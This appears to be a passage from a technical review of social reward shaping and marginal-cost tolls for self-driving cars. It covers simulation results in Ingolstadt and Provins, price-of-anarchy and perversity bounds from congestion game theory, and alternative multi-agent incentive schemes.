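The 2026 experiments are a much better test because they replace a large share of the traffic with learning cars, train them for far longer, and put delays into the reward without the hyperbolic tangent. They simulate 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, a French town. Every driver can choose among four routes. People drive for 300 days until their habits stabilize, and then some of them switch to self-driving cars. The simulator draws the remaining drivers' routes from fixed distributions based on those habits. The cars learn for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a route more likely after it has earned a high reward. Psarou and colleagues then measure travel times over 100 days without further learning and repeat each experiment with three random seeds.

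The selfish cars in these runs were competent replacements for human drivers, which makes the comparison fairer than on the two-route network. In the *URB* benchmark, cars using four standard algorithms took 8% to 14% longer in Ingolstadt than the human drivers they had replaced. In the 2026 runs, by contrast, with 40% of vehicles self-driving, selfish cars were 3.74% faster than the drivers they had replaced. This gain came partly at the expense of the remaining human drivers, who became 1.66% slower. Traffic as a whole was 0.50% faster.

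With a social weight of 0.1, human drivers lost only 1.06% and traffic as a whole gained 0.88%. The cars gained 3.79%. *URB* puts the average human trip in Ingolstadt at 4.21 minutes, so in seconds these changes are roughly as follows:

| Change in the average trip at 40% self-driving cars | Selfish cars | Social cars, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4.2 seconds longer | 2.7 seconds longer |
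| Self-driving cars | 9.4 seconds shorter | 9.6 seconds shorter |
| Everyone | 1.3 seconds shorter | 2.2 seconds shorter |

The improvement of about a second per trip adds up to roughly 17 minutes of driving across the whole city each morning. Nearly all of it went to the human drivers, who were still worse off than before the self-driving cars arrived.

The most reliable result is the benefit to human drivers of 0.60 percentage points, about three times the standard deviation between runs. The overall improvement, 0.38 points, is about as large as its standard deviation, mainly because the self-driving cars' results vary widely between runs. The cars' additional gain of 0.05 points is far smaller than its standard deviation of 0.7. Psarou and colleagues conclude that the cars are better off when they act socially, and report that the effect was consistent across both cities, all shares of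 self-driving cars and all replications. That consistency is some evidence of a benefit, but the gain is only about a tenth of a second per trip, so it is safer to conclude that the cars lose nothing by acting socially.

The cars plausibly lose nothing at such a low weight. At β = 0.1, a car gives up a faster route only if taking it would delay the other drivers, in total, by more than ten times the time the car saves. It therefore keeps its large savings and gives up only small ones.

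### Social rewards for some of the cars

Replaying every day once for each car takes so much computation that Psarou and colleagues also gave the marginal-cost term only to the cars whose routes appeared to affect total travel time most. The table shows how travel times changed from before the self-driving cars arrived, with β = 0.1 and 40% self-driving cars in Ingolstadt. A minus sign means shorter trips.

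| Cars with the marginal-cost term | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| 10%, picked at random | +1.60% | −3.75% | −0.54% |
| 10%, highest impact | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% |
| 40%, highest impact | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% |
| 50%, highest impact | +1.17% | −3.78% | −0.81% |
| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |

The random tenth of the cars produced a tenth of the full benefit to human drivers, as expected if every car mattered equally. The highest-ranked tenth produced 27% of it, the top 40% produced 68%, and the top half produced 82%. The ranking therefore identifies cars that matter more than average, even though it relies on sampled days that may not resemble the days trained cars produce. The advantage over random selection is small in absolute terms, at 0.10 percentage points, or a quarter of a second per human trip,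 and the standard deviation in each group of runs is almost 0.2 points.

Comparisons between the rows may be more reliable than those standard deviations suggest. The averages for all self-driving cars stay between 3.74% and 3.79%, although individual runs differ by much more. This would happen if each seed had a similar effect under every reward, because most of the variation would then cancel when rewards are compared. Separate results for each seed would show whether this is the case.

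The averages conceal a difference between the two groups of cars, since the selected ones gained less than those that kept the selfish reward.

### When the weight goes up

In Ingolstadt, doubling the weight to 0.2 eliminated the improvement over selfish cars. Compared with β = 0.1, human drivers gained another 0.1 percentage points, but self-driving cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole lost 0.5. The overall average was then about 0.4% better than before self-driving cars were introduced, a slightly smaller gain than with selfish cars. At β = 0.5, human drivers did better still, while self-driving cars and the city as a whole did worse. In Provins, human drivers also gained and self-driving cars lost at β = 0.5 and β = 1, and overall travel times worsened at β = 1. As the weight rose there, the two groups' travel times moved closer together until both were near the town average.

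The best weight β tested in Ingolstadt was 0.1, and 0.5 was harmful. This is not what theory would lead one to expect, because the social optimum is an equilibrium at β = 1, and Sharon and colleagues proved for continuous traffic that total travel time never rises as β increases from 0 to 1.

The results for β = 0.2 were far from what the reward should produce. If a car gives up a route at β = 0.2 that it would have kept at β = 0.1, its saving on that route must be between a tenth and a fifth of the others' loss, so other drivers should gain 5 to 10 seconds for every second the car gives up. In the simulation, the cars made up 40% of the vehicles and lost 1.3 points, which lowered the overall result by 0.52 points. Human drivers made up the other 60% and gained 0.1 points, which raised it by only 0.06. The cars therefore gave up about nine seconds for every second that human drivers gained.

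Some of this could be chance. The cars' loss at β = 0.2 is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, and there were only three runs. But the decline continued at β = 0.5, and there was a similar one in Provins, so it is probably real. Psarou and colleagues attribute it to too much weight on the social component, but that doesn't explain why the harm starts so far below β = 1. The explanations below are inferences from the design of the experiments.

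#### Human reactions and shifting baselines

Brown showed that altruistic cars can make traffic worse when the remaining drivers are selfish and settle into a new equilibrium around them. This well-known mechanism could not arise in the Ingolstadt and Provins simulations, because the human drivers' route distributions stayed fixed.

The cars can react to one another, though, so a car's choice of route can change the replayed baseline and make the reward higher for the wrong route. This error would grow with β, as the harm did.

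The design limits how often this can happen, because a car sees travel-time estimates based only on earlier vehicles with the same origin and destination. Ingolstadt has only about three vehicles per origin-destination pair, some of them driven by humans. Provins has 517 pairs for 523 vehicles, so at most six vehicles have an earlier one to learn from. Almost no car there could react to another on the same day, yet a weight of 1 still made traffic worse. Shifting baselines therefore can't explain the Provins result, though they may add to the problem in Ingolstadt.

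#### Poor equilibria

At β = 1 the cars can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse than the optimum. With hundreds of cars and four routes each, there may be many such equilibria.

Equilibria should exist. Hoefer and Skopalik's mixed potential guarantees one in a congestion game when all players have the same weight, even with fixed human traffic. Their model doesn't cover SUMO's junctions, where some cars have priority over others, but at β = 1 the total travel time is a potential even with such junctions. It is less clear why a higher weight should lead the cars to worse equilibria. This can happen, but to explain the results for β = 0.2, it would have to happen when the weight rises only slightly above 0.1.

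A test that needs fairly little computation could show whether the trained cars are in an equilibrium. Researchers would switch each of the 414 cars in Ingolstadt, one at a time, to each of its three other routes, keep the other cars' routes fixed, and calculate the switched car's shaped reward. This takes 1,242 simulations per test day and no replays with cars removed, because the removed-car baseline is the same for all four routes. The cars had not finished learning if many could raise their reward by switching, but had reached a poor equilibrium if hardly any could.

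#### Noisy measurements and unfinished learning

The marginal cost in Ingolstadt is a sum of 1,034 small differences between two simulations, and some of those differences may come from random variation rather than the missing car. Using the same seed for both simulations reduces this problem but may not remove it. According to SUMO's documentation, a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, with separate sequences for tasks such as loading vehicles and simulating how they drive. Vehicles that share a sequence take numbers from it in turn, so if one vehicle is missing, those after it can receive different numbers.

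SUMO's developers have warned users about this on the project's mailing list. Jakob (2020) writes in *Different vehicle behavior in same surroundings* that vehicles behave differently when the number or order of random draws changes. A follow-up message (Jakob, 2020) gives the example of a seed that produces the numbers 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. A group of three vehicles running alone gets 1, 3 and 5, but if two other vehicles run first, the group gets 5, 2 and 4. According to another message on the list, *remove randomness in simulation*, each vehicle draws a random factor for its preferred speed when SUMO reads it in, and this draw influences all the vehicles read in later. Users can turn this variation off, but then every vehicle has exactly the same preferred speed. How much this affected the replays in Ingolstadt depends on such settings.

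Traffic can amplify small differences even without random numbers. A car that arrives at a junction a second later may miss a green light and lose a minute. The missing car did cause that delay, but on another day, with slightly different human traffic, the same route might save somebody a minute. In the earlier study, Psarou, Akman and colleagues made the related point that in dense traffic, other drivers can't distinguish one car's effect from ordinary random variation.

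A higher β amplifies this noise. If each of the other drivers in Ingolstadt gains or loses about a second by chance, the measured marginal cost is typically off by 32 seconds. If one route saves a car 10 seconds and adds 2 seconds to the other drivers' combined travel time, the car should take it at every β used in these experiments.

| Social weight β | Route's true advantage in the reward | Typical error from noise |
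|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 32 |

If nothing else varied, a car would need about 30 times as many days to recognize the better route at β = 0.5 as at β = 0.1, and 150 times as many at β = 1. The one-second figure is only an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. A car's own travel time is a clear signal, and a higher weight obscures it with a much noisier one. The cars would then make more mistakes about their own travel times, which would explain why they lost so much without helping others.

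The human drivers' gains at higher weights don't contradict this. When the cars in *URB* chose their routes at random in Ingolstadt, their average trip took 4.81 minutes instead of 4.21, while the human drivers' average, calculated from *URB*'s figures, stayed at about 4.21 minutes. Selfish cars in the 2026 runs slowed human drivers down, so cars that choose more randomly could slow them down less by competing less for the fastest roads. Travel times alone may therefore not distinguish a fleet that is choosing routes badly from one that is making room for other drivers.

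Noise would also explain why the harm started at a higher weight in Provins. Provins had half as many vehicles, so the random errors in the marginal cost should be about 30% smaller. On the two-route network, one car can delay another by 21 seconds and only 21 other vehicles contribute noise, so random traffic did no harm there even at β = 200. Ramos and colleagues reduced congestion on realistic networks with learning drivers that in effect had a weight of 1. Their simulated travel times followed smooth delay curves, so they could calculate the marginal cost without removing any drivers.

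Noise also slows learning, which may then be unfinished when training ends. Psarou reports that selfish cars in earlier work on Ingolstadt had not converged even after many episodes. More training may not be enough, because in *URB* extending it from 6,000 to 20,000 days did not help QMIX, the most promising of the four algorithms there. REINFORCE also changes a policy in proportion to the reward, so a higher β leads to larger and more erratic steps unless the programmer rescales the rewards. A car might then settle on a bad route early and rarely try the others again.

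Noise and unfinished learning together seem the most likely explanation. They fit the results in both cities and the time the cars themselves lost. If they are the cause, the best weight was low because of how the marginal cost was measured and learned, not because of the traffic. One could measure the noise directly by repeating a simulated day with the same cars and routes but a different random seed. If total travel time changed by more than a typical car's marginal cost, averaging several replays for each car should allow the cars to learn at higher weights, but it would multiply the number of simulations, which is already in the millions.

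## When the right price still gives a bad outcome

Even when every agent knows its marginal cost exactly and has finished learning, the marginal-cost term can make traffic worse than selfishness would. At β = 1 the social optimum is always an equilibrium, but there may be other, much worse equilibria. The guarantee also assumes that everyone puts the same weight on the marginal-cost term. This assumption fails when social cars share the road with selfish drivers who react to them, or when drivers respond differently to the same toll.

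### A trap for two drivers

Roads A and B each take one minute per driver using them. Driver 1 can take A, or can take B followed by a link road that always adds 1.5 minutes. Driver 2 can take B, or can take A followed by a similar link.

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 1's minutes | Driver 2's minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and link | A and link | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| A | A and link | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
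| A | B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose both drivers start on the long routes. If driver 1 is selfish, it switches to A, because 2 minutes is less than 2.5. Driver 2's trip now takes 3.5 minutes, so driver 2 switches to B, and both end up at the social optimum with a total of 2 minutes.

With β = 1, both drivers stay on the long route because either one switching alone would raise the total from 5 to 5.5, even though the total would fall to 2 if both switched. Switching first saves driver 1 half a minute but delays driver 2 by a whole minute, so the drivers can get stuck at any weight of 0.5 or more. Selfish drivers switch because they ignore this temporary harm.

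Experimenting can get learning agents out of the trap. If driver 2 tries road B at random on a fraction ε of days, driver 1's switch to A changes the average total by 0.5 − 4ε minutes, which is a reduction when ε is above 1/8. Drivers who start out choosing at random would learn the short routes. The trap is mainly a risk for agents that are already on the long routes, perhaps because of an earlier road closure, and now rarely experiment.

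### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

At β = 1, the trap holds for any link of up to 2 minutes. With a 2-minute link, the total doesn't change if only one driver switches, and the drivers spend a total of 6 minutes instead of 2. Paccagnan and colleagues use a two-driver network with these totals to show that the price of anarchy under marginal-cost tolls is at least 3 when costs rise linearly.

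They also prove that it is never higher than 3. The main step is easiest to see when a trip on each road takes as many minutes as the road has users. Let u be the number of users on a road in some equilibrium, and v the number in the social optimum. With the toll, a road with u users costs each of them u + (u − 1) = 2u − 1, and a driver who switched to it would pay 2u + 1. In equilibrium, no driver gains by switching to the route they would take in the optimum. Adding this up over all drivers gives

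Σ u(2u − 1) ≤ Σ v(2u + 1),

where both sums run over the roads. Rearranging gives

Σ u² ≤ Σ (2uv + u + v − u²).

For whole numbers, the bracketed expression on the right is never more than 3v², so the equilibrium total, Σ u², is at most three times the optimal total, Σ v².

Without tolls the corresponding figure is only 2.5, so in the worst case marginal-cost tolls do more harm than good. The same is true for steeper costs:

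| Highest power of the number of users in the cost | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best local toll | Best fixed local toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.012 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.101 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 | 18.36 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.452 | 89.41 |

A local toll depends only on the road's own cost curve and, unless it is fixed, on how many drivers are using the road. The marginal-cost toll is also local, so the best local toll needs no more information to achieve its lower worst-case figure. Paccagnan and colleagues find the best local toll with a linear program that chooses the charge at each traffic level to make the worst case as good as possible. Even a fixed toll that ignores current traffic beats the marginal-cost toll in the worst case. For a road whose cost is a × n² with n users, the best fixed toll is 3a.

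The best local toll gives a better outcome in the worst equilibrium over all possible networks, but the marginal-cost toll guarantees that the best equilibrium is optimal, so the best local toll isn't better in general. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how much worse their tolls perform in more favorable cases.

The best available toll guarantees only a factor of 2, but even a planner who could dictate every route would face a similar limit. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that with linear costs, it is NP-hard to find routes guaranteed to be within any factor smaller than 2 of the optimum. The paper also designs tolls that achieve this factor, using information about the whole network. On roads where one more user barely changes the travel time, the factor is close to 1. For example, it would be about 1.01 if every trip took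 10 minutes plus 0.1 minutes per user.

### Better best cases and worse worst cases

Chen and colleagues show how the range of equilibria changes with the social weight β when costs are linear and everyone has the same β between 0 and 1. In the worst case, an equilibrium's total cost is (5 + 4β)/(2 + β) times the optimum, a formula they take from earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues. The best equilibrium's total cost is at most 2/(1 + β) times the optimum.

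| Social weight β | Limit for the worst equilibrium | Limit for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.57 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The second limit comes from the mixed potential, (1 − β) × Φ + β × T. With linear costs, this potential is at least (1 + β)/2 × T and at most T. The combination of routes with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, and its potential can't exceed that of the social optimum. Its total is therefore at most 2/(1 + β) times the optimal total.

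The worst equilibrium gets worse because social agents reject more switches. A switch that would eventually lead everyone to a better state may hurt others at first, and the more weight an agent gives to their welfare, the less likely it is to switch.

A higher weight made traffic worse in the Ingolstadt simulations, and poor equilibria were one possible reason. These bounds give that explanation little support, because the limit for the worst equilibrium rises only from 2.57 at β = 0.1 to 2.64 at β = 0.2. A direct test would have to switch cars in pairs, since switching one car at a time cannot reveal a trap like the one above. With 414 self-driving cars and three alternative routes each, testing every pair would take about 770,000 simulations, slightly fewer than Psarou and colleagues ran to rank the cars by impact.

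The worst-case bounds also apply to some agents that never settle. An agent's regret is its cost so far minus what that cost would have been if it had always used the best single route, given what the others did. Chen and colleagues show that if every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, the average total cost stays within the bound for the worst equilibrium.

### Why the trap fades with many small users

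In the two-driver example, each driver is half of the traffic. Suppose instead that N drivers start on each long route, and that each driver on a road adds only 1/N of a minute to the trip there. If one of the drivers on B and its link switches to A, three things happen:

- The driver saves 1.5 − 1/N minutes.
- The N drivers already on A lose 1/N of a minute each, or one minute in total.
- The N − 1 drivers still on B gain 1/N of a minute each.

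The net loss to the others is 1/N of a minute. With N = 1, a driver who switches saves half a minute and the others lose a whole minute, so a social driver doesn't switch. With N = 2, the driver saves a minute and the others lose half a minute, so a social driver switches and the trap has already disappeared.

Larger groups can still get stuck in the bad outcome if the link is shorter, but the loss is smaller. At β = 1, this happens only when the link takes at most 2/N minutes, where N is the number of drivers on each side, so total travel time is at most 1 + 2/N times the optimum. With 100 drivers on each side, that is at most 2% above the optimum.

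Paccagnan and colleagues cite an earlier result that marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of users grows on a fixed network. This is consistent with their own figures, which are for the worst network for each number of users, where a single driver can still matter. *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) also contrasts models in which individual users are negligible with models in which they are not and equilibria can differ in cost.

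City traffic has features of both models. One car among thousands hardly changes the speed of a main road, but at the junction in the two-route network, one car delayed another by 21 seconds. Traps are therefore more plausible on small roads and at junctions than on motorways.

The trap also disappears if everyone picks a single road from the same set. Chen and colleagues report that with linear costs, the price of anarchy is then 4/(3 + β), which falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers to 1 at β = 1. The ten-driver example is a game of this kind, and the ratio for its worst selfish equilibrium, 100/75, equals the formula's maximum of 4/3. At β = 1, the drivers can't get stuck because if one road has too many users, another has too few, and moving one driver from the first to the second never raises the total.

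This argument requires that each extra user add at least as much to the total cost as the one before, and that everyone have access to the same roads. Hoefer and Skopalik point out that even an entirely altruistic population can get stuck in a bad outcome if delays level off as traffic grows, or if different drivers have different roads to choose from.

Agents that choose at random can also be in a poor equilibrium. Suppose ten cars choose among ten identical roads, and a trip takes one minute for each car on the chosen road. If every car picks each road with probability 1/10, total travel time averages 19 minutes, compared with 10 if each car takes a different road. Chen and colleagues prove that no car can do better by changing only its own probabilities, whatever its weight between 0 and 1. This equilibrium is fragile, though, because if one car slightly favors a road, the others gain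 by avoiding it.

### Selfish drivers who fill the gap

A different problem arises when only some drivers are social. If the social drivers leave a crowded road, selfish drivers may take their place. Brown measures the possible harm with the perversity index, which is the total travel time with some social drivers divided by the total if everyone were selfish, in the worst case over a class of networks. An index of 1 means social drivers never increase total travel time in that class.

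Brown's example has three roads. Scaled up to 500 self-driving cars and 500 human drivers, and with a slightly shorter detour to avoid ties, it looks like this:

| Road | Minutes per trip | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 19 | Everyone |
| Main road | 1 for every 50 vehicles on it | Everyone |
| Side road | 10 | Human drivers only |

If everyone is selfish, 500 vehicles use the main road, and the other 500, all human-driven, use the side road. Every trip takes 10 minutes.

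Now suppose the self-driving cars have a weight of 1. A car on the main road spends 10 minutes there and delays the others by about 10 minutes in total. Its shaped cost is 20, compared with 19 on the detour, so it takes the detour. That makes the main road slightly faster than the side road, and a human driver switches from the side road to the main road. The main road is then as slow as before, and the next car faces the same choice. In the end, all 500 cars take the detour and all 500 human drivers use the main road. The cars' trips take 19 minutes and the human drivers' trips still take 10, so the average has risen from 10 minutes to 14.5.

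Each car gave up 9 minutes, and nobody gained anything. The removal counterfactual is misleading here because it keeps the human drivers on their old routes. It therefore credits each car with a benefit to others that disappears when another driver takes the car's place. The 2026 simulations excluded this replacement effect by holding the human drivers' habits fixed.

As the detour approaches 20 minutes, the ratio approaches 1.5, which is the worst possible for linear costs. Brown's general formula covers continuous traffic on series-parallel networks, which consist of single roads joined end to end or side by side, in any combination. If a fraction r of the traffic is selfish and the rest has β = 1, the perversity index is

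1 + (γ − 1) × min(r, 1 − r).

Here min(r, 1 − r) is the smaller group's share. The number γ is the largest possible ratio of ℓ(x) + x × ℓ′(x) to the trip time ℓ(x), and it measures how steeply delays rise. It equals 2 for linear costs and p + 1 if costs can rise with the p-th power of traffic.

The proof is simple when the share of selfish drivers, r, is at least one half. On these networks, the selfish drivers' average trip never gets longer when others become social, and a social driver's trip takes at most γ times as long as before. The average trip overall therefore takes at most r + (1 − r) × γ times as long, which is the formula for this case. Smaller values of r require a longer argument.

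The index is highest when half the population is social and half is selfish. For linear costs, its maximum is 1.5, whereas the price of anarchy for selfish continuous traffic is 4/3. A half-social population can therefore fall further behind a selfish one than a selfish one can fall behind the optimum. With the fourth-power delays of the Bureau of Public Roads curve, the maximum index is 3 and the price of anarchy is about 2.15. If 40% of vehicles are social, the index is 1.4 for linear delays and 2.6 for fourth-power delays.

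A lower weight limits the damage in the three-road example. A car on the main road has a shaped cost of 10 + 10β, so it uses the detour only if the detour takes less than 10 + 10β minutes. At β = 0.1, the weight that worked best in Ingolstadt, the cars would lose at most a minute each, and the average trip would be at most 5% longer.

### When more social drivers always help

The three-road example depends on the side road being closed to the self-driving cars. If they could use it, they would choose it over the detour, and every trip would take 10 minutes again. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, turn this into a general condition. They consider continuous traffic between one origin and one destination, on a series-parallel network where delays are polynomials with no negative coefficients. If two conditions hold, increasing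 the share of social drivers never raises total travel time:

- Social and selfish drivers can use all the same routes.
- Drivers can use every route that the layout of the roads makes possible. Hill and Brown call such a network Braess-resistant, after Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's trip longer.

A ban on a single turn can violate the second condition. In Hill and Brown's example, scaled here to 2,000 drivers, a trip has two stages. In each stage, drivers choose between a road that takes 10 minutes per 1,000 drivers on it and a fixed-time road that takes 10 minutes. The ban is on the turn from the first fixed-time road to the second, so no driver can take both. Drivers can also skip both stages by taking a 30-minute bypass.

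| | All selfish | Half social, half selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drivers | Congestible road, then steady road: 20 minutes | Selfish, both congestible roads: 20 minutes |
| 1,000 drivers | Steady road, then congestible road: 20 minutes | Social, bypass: 30 minutes |
| Average | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |

A social driver who used one congestible road and one steady road would spend 20 minutes driving and delay others by 10, for a total of 30, the same as the bypass. If the bypass were slightly shorter, social drivers would strictly prefer it. As in the three-road example, the selfish drivers take over the space and gain nothing. If the authorities lifted the ban, the social drivers could use the two steady roads, and everyone's trip would take 20 minutes.

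When both conditions hold, every additional social driver can be useful. The ten-driver example uses whole cars instead of continuous traffic, but it follows the same pattern:

| Drivers with β = 1 | Drivers on the narrow road | Total driver-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 or 10 | 91 or 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 91 |
| 2 | 8 | 84 |
| 3 | 7 | 79 |
| 4 | 6 | 76 |
| 5 or more | 5 | 75 |

Hoefer and Skopalik define the optimal anarchy threshold as the smallest number of altruists that makes every equilibrium optimal. Here it is five. On some networks no such number exists, because even when everyone is an altruist, they can settle in an equilibrium that isn't optimal. Finding the smallest number that makes at least one equilibrium optimal is NP-hard for series-parallel networks with whole cars, but there is an efficient method when everyone picks one road from the same set.

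Most cities don't meet Hill and Brown's conditions. Their streets form grids rather than series-parallel networks, traffic has many origins and destinations, and turn bans are common. Social cars won't necessarily do harm in these cities, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they won't. The theorem also covers only fully selfish drivers and drivers with β = 1, and Hill and Brown leave mixtures of intermediate weights to future work.

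### Drivers who respond differently to tolls

Tolls can create a mixed population even if every driver is selfish. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) models a driver's cost as travel time plus s times the toll, where s is the driver's sensitivity to tolls. Under a marginal-cost toll, s plays the role of the social weight β.

A toll authority therefore faces the same problem in the two-stage network. If half the drivers ignore tolls and the other half have a sensitivity of 1, marginal-cost tolls raise the average trip from 20 minutes to 25. Brown and Marden show that tolls can also do harm when every driver is sensitive to them, if some are only very slightly sensitive.

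No other local toll avoids the problem. Brown and Marden prove that if sensitivities can be arbitrarily close to zero, any local toll that lowers the price of anarchy must make traffic worse on some network. They start with simple networks on which selfish traffic is already optimal. A toll that never does harm must leave that traffic unchanged, and this is possible only if the toll has the form

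κ₁ × ℓ(x) + κ₂ × x × ℓ′(x).

The first term is proportional to travel time, so on its own it never changes which route is best. A toll can therefore improve traffic only if it includes some of the second term, the marginal cost. But for any positive κ₂, Brown and Marden can adjust the delays on a similar two-stage network so that the toll makes traffic worse.

Tolls can guarantee more on parallel roads, where everyone chooses one of several separate roads between the same two places. Marginal-cost tolls never do harm there if the authority scales them to the most sensitive drivers, so that those drivers act as if β were 1 and everyone else acts as if it were lower. The remaining inefficiency depends on how much sensitivities vary. For linear delays, let b be the lowest sensitivity divided by the highest. The price of anarchy is then

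4 / [(1 + b) × (3 − b)].

This is 1.33 if some drivers ignore tolls completely, 1.16 if the least sensitive drivers respond a quarter as strongly as the most sensitive, 1.07 if they respond half as strongly, and 1 if all drivers respond equally.

Higher tolls can improve on these figures. The authority adds a charge proportional to travel time and raises the marginal-cost part with it. Once tolls are so high that drivers hardly consider the time itself, they all compare routes by toll alone, and differences in sensitivity no longer matter. When the least sensitive drivers respond a quarter as strongly, making the marginal-cost part ten times as large lowers the price of anarchy from 1.16 to about 1.01. But the model assumes that everyone still makes the trip, however expensive it becomes.

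Tolls are also risky when the authority doesn't know how sensitive drivers are to them, even if all drivers are equally sensitive. On general networks, the tolls of this form that minimize the price of anarchy have a perversity index equal to their price of anarchy, so the networks with the worst results would have had better results without tolls.

Shaped rewards avoid this problem within one company's fleet, but two companies may choose different weights.

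### A checklist

Before giving agents a weight of 1 or charging the equivalent toll, a designer can check the following conditions.

1. No single agent noticeably slows the others, or everyone chooses one road from the same set and each extra user raises the total cost by at least as much as the last. Otherwise there may be traps. Training from several different starting routes, and comparing the final totals, can reveal some of them.
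2. All agents have the same weight. With unequal weights and whole cars, an equilibrium may not exist unless delays rise linearly. It does exist if everyone picks a single road and each extra car adds at least as much delay as the last.
3. Selfish drivers don't change their routes in response to the social agents. If they do, the safe case is a series-parallel network between one origin and one destination, with every route open to everyone. Elsewhere, the designer should simulate human drivers who adapt and compare the result with an all-selfish population that has also had time to adapt.
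4. All drivers respond equally to a toll, and the authority knows how strongly. On parallel roads, it is enough to scale the toll to the most sensitive drivers, although the result may then fall short of the optimum.

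## Other ways to align individual incentives with social welfare

Marginal-cost shaping requires choosing a weight and measuring how much each agent harms the others, often by replaying the day without that agent. Other methods avoid one or both steps, but they need different information and usually offer weaker guarantees.

Researchers mostly test these methods on social dilemmas, games in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but the group does worse when all of them do. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each. Cleanup is a larger game in which agents earn a point for each apple they pick.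 Apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river, and cleaning the river earns no points.

### One reward for the whole team

A designer can give every agent the group's total as its reward, which is −T in the traffic examples. This requires no replays and no record of who delayed whom. The equilibria are the same as with marginal-cost shaping at β = 1, including any traps, but the reward is noisier.

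In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents to maximize their summed rewards in Cleanup. Only two learned to pick apples, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The group collected about 40 apples per episode, a third of what it collected under a different objective. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between an agent's actions and its reward, since each agent receives points for other agents' apples whatever it does.

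Short training may also have contributed, because these agents had only 300,000 steps. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents for 5 million steps in Cleanup. Each agent's reward was close to the team's total, combining its own points with a weighted average of the others' recent points. Those agents collected 1,530 apples per episode. The two totals are not comparable because the maps and episode lengths differ, but agents can evidently learn to clean a river for one another's benefit with enough training.

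A team reward is a sensible first choice for a few agents whose actions clearly affect the total. Urgun and Gungor's two chefs, for example, learned to cooperate once they shared their bonuses equally. With hundreds of cars, the marginal-cost term is worth the extra computation if the replays are accurate enough to cancel most of the noise.

### Weights on other agents' payoffs

An agent's reward can also include the other agents' payoffs, multiplied by a weight. In traffic, the reward would be minus the agent's own travel time, minus β times everyone else's. If the others' choices stay fixed, this reward ranks routes in the same order as the marginal-cost reward with the same β. It needs no replays, but like the team reward, it is noisier than the marginal-cost reward.

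A fixed weight leaves an agent open to exploitation by selfish ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *SA-IGA*, therefore let each agent adjust its own weight, w, while it learns. The agent maximizes

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × average payoff of all agents,

and after each round it updates the weight:

new w = old w + step size × (own payoff − average payoff).

The weight w stays between 0 and 1. An agent that earns more than the average becomes more social, and one that earns less becomes more selfish. Because the average includes the agent's own payoff, w differs from β. With two players, β = w/(2 − w).

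In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points, and the cooperator loses 3. Cooperation is therefore stable when β is above 2/3 for both players, which corresponds to a w above 0.8. If both weights are below 0.4, mutual defection is stable instead. Zhang and colleagues started their agents at 0.85, just above the threshold, and all 20 random starting policies led to cooperation. Their proof shows only that players already close to cooperation will stay there, although they say that sufficiently social players will always end up cooperating.

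Against a selfish opponent, the social agent's weight fell and it learned to defect. The same happened in a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. Three social agents all contributed, but the social agents stopped when one or two of the players were selfish. Zhang and colleagues also compared the practical version of the method with two other learning algorithms in 100 random two-player games, where each player's payoffs ranged from 1 to 4. The two players' combined payoff averaged 7.24 with the new method and about 6.5 with each of the others.

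An adjustable weight would help in Brown's three-road example, where 500 social cars take a 19-minute detour and selfish drivers fill the space they leave. The average trip in that example takes 14.5 minutes, so the social cars' weights would fall until they returned to the main road. But the same rule moves agents away from a social optimum that treats them unequally. At the optimum of the ten-driver example, the five drivers on the wide road take 10 minutes, while the average is 7.5, so their weights would fall until one of them switched to the narrow road. The drivers already there would become more social, so the group might end up taking turns, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

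Psychologists express the weight as an angle, called social value orientation. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, use it for self-driving cars on a highway:

reward = own payoff × cos φ + others' payoff × sin φ.

At an angle of 0° the car is selfish, at 45° it gives both parts equal weight, and at 90° it ignores its own payoff. Dividing by cos φ shows that the angle corresponds to a β of tan φ.

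In their simulation, a vehicle on a ramp has to merge into traffic before the ramp ends. The self-driving cars have to make room for it, and no car can do so alone. When all the self-driving cars gave weight to everyone else, 12.2% of human-driven vehicles failed to merge, compared with 74.4% when only one did. Most merges also failed when the self-driving cars gave weight to one another but not to human drivers.

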